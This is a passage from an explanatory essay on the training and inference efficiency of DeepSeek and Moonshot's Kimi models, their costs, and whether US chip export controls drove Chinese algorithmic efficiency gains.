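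DeepSeek dealt with this by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It divided the model's intermediate results into groups of 128 numbers and its weights into 128-by-128 blocks. The chips regularly moved running totals into a 32-bit format to keep rounding errors from building up, and they handled the most sensitive parts, including the router and the core of attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

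This engineering let DeepSeek get about as much arithmetic out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100, even though the H800 has slower links and V3's design sends far more traffic over them. The main phase of V3's training took 2.664 million GPU hours. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The same calculation for Llama on H100s also gives about 340 trillion. V3's saving in arithmetic therefore led to an equal saving in chip time.

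DeepSeek later took the overlapping further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes splitting the experts into waves, so that calculation on one wave starts while the tokens for the next are still arriving. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, each gigabyte per second of link speed can supply 6.1 trillion operations per second, and links faster than that bring little benefit. This matters for policy because the 2022 chip rules relied on slow links to make the permitted chips unattractive.

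### Saving memory when the model runs

Running a model after training also takes compute, and one of V3's best-known techniques mainly helps with that. In the attention step, the model computes a key and a value for each token, two lists of numbers that represent the information later tokens can use. For each new token, the model checks all the earlier keys and draws on the values whose keys match. The chips store the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them every time. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it can take up more memory than anything except the model itself.

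Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, stores a compressed summary of the keys and values instead. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. Each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 576 numbers, from which each head can compute its key and value. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, this shrinks the cache from about 512 gigabytes, which would require seven H800s, to nine, which fits easily on one.

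But few rivals stored everything. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share their keys and values, which reduces the count to 2,048 per layer. DeepSeek's method uses between a quarter and a third as much memory per layer as this more realistic baseline.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. When generating text, the model can propose the second token early and check it at the next step. DeepSeek found that 85% to 90% of these proposals were right, which made output about 1.8 times as fast.

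Together these methods explain much of DeepSeek's pricing. Huawei's engineers, in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), cite an average of 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800 that DeepSeek used to generate text, or 6.7 million tokens an hour. If an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent, generating a million tokens costs about $0.30 in chip time, against the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1. The true cost was higher, because separate chips process users' prompts and others sit idle when demand is low, but DeepSeek was not obviously selling below cost.

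### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek made R1 without a second large training run. It started from V3 and improved the model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful attempts more likely. The tasks were mainly mathematics and programming problems, because a simple program can check the answers, which avoids paying people to grade them.

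The standard method of the time trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well each attempt was going. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model writes 16 answers to a problem and four are correct, those four score 1 and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards the correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on a base model that can already solve some of the problems, which is why R1's low cost cannot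 be considered separately from V3's.

DeepSeek first tried this without showing V3 any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on a demanding American mathematics competition from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer during training. The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples at the start and more rounds of training afterwards.

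The training was cheap, but R1's long chains of reasoning made it more expensive to run and took up more of the cache.

### Longer texts in V3.2, V4 and Kimi K3

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Later work focused mainly on long texts because of this, and because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, accumulate long records of what they have done.

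*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a small component called the lightning indexer, which gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still has to process every earlier token, but *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that this takes modest compute because the indexer works with short lists of numbers, while the compute for the main attention step now grows only in proportion to the length of the text. DeepSeek added the indexer by continuing to train an existing model, so it did not have to train a new one from scratch.

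V4 combines this selection with compression. Some layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and then select the most relevant merged entries. Others merge much larger groups and attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most. For a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 uses and 10% of the cache, although it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash uses 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. The gains are smaller for short texts, where attention is not the main source of computation.

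Moonshot AI saved compute differently in the earlier Kimi K2, by using 64 attention heads where V3 had 128. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes on the model, reports that doubling the number of heads would have added 83% to the operations at 128,000 tokens and lowered the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

In Kimi K3, three quarters of the attention layers keep no list of past tokens. Each head in these layers has a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers. When a new token arrives, the model lets old entries fade, removes what the table held under a similar key, and writes in the new information. The work per token is the same at the start of a text as after a million tokens. But a table of fixed size can't reproduce every detail from far back, so Moonshot put one layer of DeepSeek's latent attention after every three of these layers.

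According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3's mixed design adds 27 kibibytes to the cache per token, compared with 105 if every layer used latent attention. At a million tokens, that is about 28 gigabytes instead of 107. Below about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design takes more memory because the tables have their full size from the start. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that companies save money by reusing a model's work on text it has already processed. To do this with K3, they must store copies of the tables at intervals, which takes more memory as the text gets longer.

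K3 also takes the mixture of experts much further than V3, with 16 of 896 experts working on each token. At that scale, DeepSeek's small fixed adjustments either overshoot or take too long to even out the load, so Moonshot calculates each expert's adjustment directly from the distribution of scores. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces this and several other parts of K3 back to DeepSeek's publications. DeepSeek, in turn, cites Moonshot's work on Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that helps a model learn more from each training step, and used Muon for most of V4.

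Cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists a price of $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million for cached input. At the 90% cache reuse that Moonshot reports for programming, input averages $0.57 per million tokens. But Taboga notes that K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, while the median model generated 63 million. K3's output tokens were half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the tests cost only 29% less with K3, and it ran at less than half the speed.

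### The compute behind the later models

The same formula gives estimates for the newer models. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the successor, reports 104 billion active parameters.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
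| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion / 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion | – | 6.2 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |

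K3's training compute depends on how much text Moonshot used. It would be about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with as many tokens as K2, and about 2.1 × 10^25 with as many as V4-Pro, which would put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. All these estimates cover only the main phase of training and leave out reinforcement learning, which has grown a great deal since R1.

V4-Flash is the clearest sign of progress in the table. It took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base version beat the base version of V3.2, a direct descendant of V3, on most benchmarks. Besides better design, more training text certainly contributed, and better text probably did too.

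Moonshot estimates that K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributes the gain to its new architecture, better data and better training methods. One component of the architecture lets each layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. According to Chen and colleagues, this component alone improves efficiency by a factor of 1.25. If the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of two.

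Both companies got more out of each operation, but they also used more compute to train their best models. V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3, and K3 takes more than three times as much per token as K2.

### The "$6 million" figure

The figure of about $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 covers the final training run, and DeepSeek never claimed that it was the full cost of building the model. DeepSeek multiplied the run's GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training phase took 2.664 million hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the finishing stages took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

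The report states in the same passage that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. These can be expensive, since a lab tries out many ideas on smaller models before it commits to one. The sum also leaves out failed runs, salaries and the collection of training text. It counts DeepSeek's 2,048 chips only for the eight weeks they worked on V3, although the company had to have a cluster before it could begin. For this reason, when Epoch AI studied spending at OpenAI and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, it counted the final training runs separately from their other research compute.

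R1's cost came out later. Taboga cites a peer-reviewed account that puts its reinforcement learning stage at about $294,000. Adding the cost of V3 brings the final runs for both models to about $5.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

Many comparisons set a narrow cost figure for DeepSeek against a broad one for another lab. Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost* contrasted V3's $5.57 million with the more than $500 million that Meta had reportedly invested in Llama 3, about 90 times as much. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, about 11 times V3's figure. The Stanford AI Index, which Taboga also cites, estimated $170 million for the same Llama model. All three Llama figures may be reasonable for what they count, but only the $62 million is comparable with DeepSeek's.

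Taboga cautions that DeepSeek's costs are mostly self-reported and that later analyses questioned them. The figure for the final training run is still believable, because it requires the chips to run at about a third of their 16-bit peak, which Meta also achieved, and anyone can count the parameters in the published model. DeepSeek's other spending is far less certain. Closed American models may also have been cheaper to train than Llama suggests. Creative Strategies notes that Anthropic put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after R1, at "tens of millions" of dollars.

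## Did US chip controls cause the efficiency gains?

Export controls probably explain some details of DeepSeek's engineering, but only a small part of its efficiency. Testing the backfire claim means comparing what Chinese labs did with what they would have done if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Nobody can observe the latter, but it can be partly inferred from the plans Chinese labs made before they ran short of chips and from the behaviour of American labs, which had plenty.

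*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports that the network used to train V3 was designed to link up to 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". According to CSIS, Liang Wenfeng said in 2023 that his hedge fund had always tried to deploy as much computing power as possible to run larger experiments. With unlimited chips, DeepSeek would therefore probably have built a much larger cluster. It is harder to know whether its engineers would still have worked so hard to use each chip well.

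Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, called China's new training methods "a direct result" of the controls. It reasoned that engineers with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it efficiently. This explains the mechanism more clearly than most Chinese versions of the claim do.

### What the weakened chip changed

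V3's design contains some direct evidence for the backfire claim. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training. That method needs fast links because it splits each calculation among several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links. He took this as strong evidence that the company really had used H800s.

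But the slow links explain less than this suggests. The worst bottleneck in training V3 was the network between servers, and Nvidia had slowed only the links inside them. An H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same server and only 50 to other servers. DeepSeek restricted each token to four servers because of this four-to-one gap. On an H100, which has faster internal links, the gap would have been nine to one, so the same restriction would have made at least as much sense. DeepSeek's compressed cache and eight-bit training have even less to do with the H800, because they save memory and arithmetic, and Nvidia had not reduced the chip's memory or its speed at this kind of arithmetic.

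The timing is consistent with the claim that US chip controls caused the efficiency gains, but does not confirm it. DeepSeek published its main techniques in 2024, after the first controls. However, the company was founded in 2023, so it has no earlier record for comparison.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese AI research as a whole before and after the controls. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms linked to saving compute, then compared Chinese and American counts in each quarter with those in the third quarter of 2022, the last before the controls. China's count rose relative to America's in several areas, including compressing models, running them faster and adapting them with less compute. This is consistent with the controls having changed what Chinese researchers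 worked on. However, the study counted papers on these topics rather than measuring their share of all papers. Chinese AI publishing was growing quickly in general, so some of the rise may reflect that growth.

### What the labs say about scarcity

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, came close to making the backfire claim at a Beijing summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that rich labs sometimes waste chips, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems to work together. "If you're very rich, there's little incentive to do that," he added. According to an unconfirmed transcript of an investor meeting, published in translation by The Low Down (2026), Liang made a similar remark about American labs and costs: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

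Both men know the work firsthand, and their explanation is plausible. But they were comparing rich labs with poor ones, and Chinese labs are short of money as well as chips. Liang said in the same transcript that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality data labelling as its American rivals, a problem that more chips would not solve.

Competition inside China also gives labs a reason to cut costs. Liang thought the United States had perhaps three companies building general-purpose models, while China had far too many. He said Chinese prices were already low enough for a price war, and expected the companies that controlled their costs to earn a little more than the rest. A lab in that market would want cheap training and inference even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

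### Efficiency was rising everywhere

For years, American labs had also been cutting the compute they needed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that, over the long run, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, twelve years would bring 18 halvings, a reduction of about 262,000-fold.

That total is less precise than it sounds. A widely used estimate, published in 2024 by Anson Ho and others, is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports it as a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using 8.4 months instead of 8 lowers the twelve-year total to about 145,000. A halving time of 14.3 months gives about a thousand, and 4.5 months gives about four billion.

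Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate by combining results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They described the score with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in each generation shared a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year. However, k varied widely between the three generations, and the plausible yearly reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold.

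Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead tried to build up the total from individual innovations, and could account for an improvement of about 2.1-fold a year. A halving every eight months is equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. The estimates differ on speed, but the trend they measure began a decade before the controls, and researchers with free access to chips produced much of it. The controls are therefore not needed to explain efficiency gains at a Chinese lab that kept up with the trend.

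### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He compared V3 with American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained nine to twelve months earlier. Over that time, the trend would cut the cost of training an equally good model by a factor of three to four. He judged V3 to be weaker, by an amount worth another factor of two in cost. The trend therefore predicted that V3 would cost about an eighth as much to train as the older American models.

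Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 was about five times lower, which put V3 behind the trend. V3 would have been ahead only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million. Amodei therefore concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best" and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

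His fourfold rate is reasonable. RAND reports that hardware performance for a given price doubles every two years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms gives about four. But DeepSeek's H800s were no newer than the chips American labs were using in early 2024, so it may be fairer to leave out the hardware gain. In that case, V3 would beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $32 million, which is quite possible.

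The result depends even more on which model V3 is compared with. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3, and a fourfold annual trend would cut costs by a factor of 1.8 in that time. V3's final training run took 11 times less chip time than Llama's. That makes V3 look far ahead of the trend, but mostly because Meta had chosen a dense model. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter controls. His argument makes it hard to call V3 a break with the past, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek would have fallen behind the trend if chips had not been scarce.

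### Old habits and early chips

DeepSeek's engineers had reasons to care about efficiency before any controls existed. CSIS traces this concern to the parent fund, High-Flyer. Firms that trade by algorithm can make money by reacting a few billionths of a second before their rivals, so they constantly tune their chips, networks and data centres. American AI labs told CSIS that they recruit engineers from the same industry for this reason. High-Flyer cared more about speed than computing costs, but much of the skill carries over.

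The fund also had a large stock of chips. By Liang's account, it grew from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and by mid-2022 only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many A100s. RAND suggests that this early stock may have contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency, because a lab with more chips can test more ideas.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) supports this suggestion. It distinguishes methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs, and puts mixture of experts in the second category, with the greatest benefit above about 10^23 FLOP. A lab with very few chips would therefore have had little reason to adopt mixture of experts, V3's most important technique for saving compute.

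RAND goes further, arguing that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with hardly any compute would lead the field. This refutes only a crude version of the backfire claim, in which less compute is always better. A more careful proponent could argue that moderate scarcity works best, because a lab then has enough chips to experiment but too few to waste. DeepSeek in 2024 fits that description well, but so would a lab with a limited budget in any country.

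### How much compute does a new algorithm need?

Even if the controls did not cause most of the efficiency gains, they could have prevented those gains, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Barnett (2025) measured how much they need in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and worries that more efficient algorithms will undermine limits on compute.

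Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers had used to train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the design behind almost all language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory needs among many chips, took negligible computation, but testing it required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 took negligible computation. Most of these are quicker ways of doing the same calculation, so a short test is enough.

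Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under two separate caps. One limited total computation to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the other limited hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either cap. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for it. The most compute-intensive innovation on his list, an early form of multi-token prediction, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster could have done that in less than a week at the speed it reached in training V3.

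This result supports the Chinese argument that the controls are futile. If a country still has thousands of good chips, Washington can't stop it from improving its algorithms. Barnett reached this conclusion even though he would like limits on compute to work. But the result does little to support the claim that the controls backfired, because researchers can come up with ideas that need few chips whether or not there is a shortage.

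Only five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists in V3 were DeepSeek's own, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Eleven of the other 12 came from outside China, and the last came from a Chinese company in 2021, before the controls. Most of the methods behind V3 therefore came from people who faced no chip controls.

DeepSeek's own five methods took relatively large amounts of compute to develop. The method of balancing work among experts took the least, at 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the others took between 8.6 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so DeepSeek could not have developed any of the five in the same form under the GPT-2 cap. The export controls left the company with far more compute than that cap would have.

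Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the labs used more compute than he counts. They might also have managed with less, by running smaller tests and stopping the poor ones sooner. He accepts that a shortage of compute could lead researchers to methods that need less of it, which is a mild form of the backfire claim. The compute used to develop innovations is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, and compute limits that made little difference in 2024 could begin to matter.

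Barnett's count also gives minor adjustments the same weight as major breakthroughs, and some breakthroughs show their full value only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. An idea like this can look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab with few chips may drop it too soon. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

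### A change of direction or a gain?

There is fair evidence that the controls changed the direction of Chinese research. DeepSeek built a smaller cluster than its network allowed and avoided a method that needed fast links, and Chinese researchers may have turned towards saving compute more generally. But the controls left China better off only if they also produced enough extra efficiency to make up for the missing chips.

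DeepSeek installed about an eighth of the 16,384 chips its network could hold. If it would otherwise have filled the network, the controls would have had to make it eight times as efficient just to keep its effective compute the same, on top of any gains it would have made anyway. V3's entire efficiency advantage over Llama was only about elevenfold, and most of that came from an already familiar design. DeepSeek might never have bought that many chips, but even a doubling of efficiency would be hard to attribute to the controls.

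CSIS notes that Nvidia could sell every AI chip its suppliers made, so the ones it could not sell to China went to other customers, most of them American. Lin also described a drawback of scarcity in the same remarks in which he praised its benefits. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models.

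*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side, citing a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation at the companies they affected. Those companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But they make chips rather than AI models, and a company that has to replace a foreign supplier will spend more on research even if it would have preferred to keep the supplier.

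The Brookings commentary makes a longer-term argument that this evidence doesn't refute. It predicts that China will eventually make its own leading chips, and that Chinese labs will then combine plentiful hardware with the efficient methods they learned when chips were scarce. That would give the labs an advantage only if they stayed more efficient than their American rivals until the chips arrived. But DeepSeek has published nearly all of its main techniques, and CSIS reported in 2025 that American companies were already using them.

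## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Better algorithms let a country with fewer chips build models as good as last year's best and run them cheaply, but it can catch up with a better-equipped rival only if the rival makes less use of those algorithms. Chinese labs probably do get more out of each chip than American ones, but not enough to make up for a disadvantage of seven or eight to one.

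### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens as AI gets cheaper to train. Hardware prices determine how many operations a developer's money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield:

performance = algorithms(hardware(spending))

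Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, large or small, buys more performance.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a big AI company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new ability. After one round of algorithmic improvements the big company can build one. After another the smaller company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the big company has a much better model, so the others remain behind.

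The substitution claim relies on the access effect and leaves out the performance effect.

The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute doesn't help there. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that has to recognise only twenty commands won't improve with a better grasp of rare words. But Pilz and colleagues expect even a slight edge to bring large rewards in competitive work such as trading or litigation.

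### From chips to months

Suppose American labs have eight units of compute and Chinese labs have one. If both adopt a technique that triples their efficiency, their effective compute rises to 24 and three units, and the ratio is still eight to one. If only the Chinese labs improve and become four times as efficient, the ratio falls to two to one. If they become seven times as efficient, it falls to 1.14 to one, close to parity.

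A ratio can be converted into time by asking how long ago the leader had what the follower has now:

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If the leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year, an eightfold deficit puts a rival 1.5 years behind. Actual growth is probably faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the physical compute used to train notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Algorithms have added a long-run gain of about 2.8-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives about 11.5-fold annual growth in effective compute.

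| Eight times as many chips in America, and... | Ratio of effective compute | Lag at 4-fold growth | Lag at 11.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| both sides equally efficient | 8 | 18 months | 10 months |
| Chinese labs 4 times as efficient | 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Chinese labs 7 times as efficient | 1.14 | 1 month | under 1 month |

When the whole field advances faster, the same shortfall in chips produces a shorter lag. At the higher growth rate, a country with an eighth of the chips and no special skill would be only ten months behind. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the follower is unusually efficient. It also doesn't mean the leader's advantage is small, since the field may change a great deal in ten months.

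### The visitors' estimate

The best-known figure for China's advantage in efficiency comes from Azhar and Petrovic (2026), who write the newsletter Exponential View. They argue that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as ordinary scaling would predict, and that the American controls drove them to it, much as scarce steel and capital drove Toyota to lean production. Their account, published in May 2026, describes a week in which a group of foreign AI writers and researchers visited 14 AI and robotics labs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. The Chinese site Huxiu carried a translation titled *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* ("Chinese AI may be re-enacting Toyota's comeback against Detroit").

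Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the American AI industry had three times as much usable compute as China's in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. That put China at the end of 2025 about where the United States had been two years earlier. They assume that half of China's compute was serving users, which would leave its labs with as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. If ability depended on compute alone, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. But DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

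Their range is easy to reproduce. If American compute grew eightfold in two years, it grew about 2.8-fold a year. If a Chinese model uses the compute of two years ago but matches an American model from eight months ago, it has made up for 16 months of growth, which is a factor of four. If its compute is that of mid-2023 instead, it has made up for 22 months, a factor of 6.7. With a lag of three months, the shortest DeepSeek gave, the range rises to about six to ten.

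The higher figure is flawed because it sets aside half of China's compute for serving users but counts nearly all of America's as available for training. Azhar and Petrovic say that most American compute went to training in 2023, but by 2025 American companies were also serving enormous numbers of people. If they too used half their compute to serve users, the estimate falls back to four.

Even a factor of four overstates Chinese labs' efficiency advantage over American labs today, because the calculation assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant. If algorithms improved at their long-run rate, an American lab could also rebuild its own eight-month-old model with half the original compute. Chinese labs would then be about twice as efficient as their American rivals, so an eightfold deficit in chips would become a fourfold deficit in effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues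 estimated a faster trend, a sixfold gain a year, which would reduce the Chinese advantage to only about 1.2 times.

What remains after accounting for the known chips may not be efficiency either. It includes anything else that might narrow the gap, such as distillation from American models, chips missing from the count, or training aimed at popular benchmarks. Azhar and Petrovic themselves warn that developers can game benchmarks. On the other hand, the typical Chinese lab may be more efficient than the national figures suggest, because it works with a smaller share of a smaller total of training compute. Five companies control most American training compute, while in China even the food-delivery company Meituan trains its own models.

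Other observers describe a similar gap but do not credit efficiency for it. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), put the American lead at six to nine months and its compute advantage at roughly seven to one. The newsletter Understanding AI, whose reporter Kai Williams was in the group that toured the labs, drew a lesson nearly opposite to Azhar and Petrovic's. Its *A big lesson of my China visit* (2026) argues that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry.

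### Can one side stay more efficient?

An advantage in efficiency lasts only while the other side can't or won't copy it. Azhar and Petrovic describe how fast good ideas spread among Chinese labs, though some labs told them that a change must improve efficiency by at least 20% to be adopted. Within about a year of DeepSeek introducing its compressed attention cache, Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group were all using it or developing models with it. American labs have adopted DeepSeek's published techniques too.

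American labs share much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Undisclosed methods spread mainly when employees change jobs or another lab works them out independently. Because of this secrecy, if either side has efficient methods that the other lacks, it is more likely to be the Americans. Outsiders also can't measure how efficient the leading American labs are, so anyone comparing them with Chinese labs has to infer their efficiency from the finished models.

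The case for a lasting Chinese advantage therefore rests on the idea that scarcity pushes labs to become more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Fortune that a shortage of compute had led Chinese labs to cut the calculations in attention about tenfold (Osmonbekov, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another reason why scarcity might encourage new designs. A lab whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more when an untested design fails, so it may prefer a familiar one.

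Epoch AI still doubts that labs with a tenth of the compute can innovate faster than the leaders. The richest labs have more compute for experiments and can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws and reasoning models.

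Copying the leading labs' methods is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a copier has to work out what the leader did and then train a new model. If that training takes three months, the leader gains three months even when the method is obvious from the start. Labs with more computing power also copy those with less. Epoch AI concludes that none of this is likely to make up for a tenfold deficit in computing power, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would.

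### Some gains grow with scale

In the arithmetic above, a shared technique left the ratio at eight because it helped both sides equally. Some techniques give a larger gain to the side with more compute, so they would widen the gap even if both sides had them.

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They measure the gain from each advance by dividing the compute the old method needs for a given result by the compute the new one needs. From published work, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent advances are much smaller. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the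 order of the words, each give a gain of about 1.7.

They also trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to test some of these techniques directly. A score above 1 means the technique saved compute.

| Technique | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
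| Attention keys and values shared by all heads | 0.67 | 0.93 |
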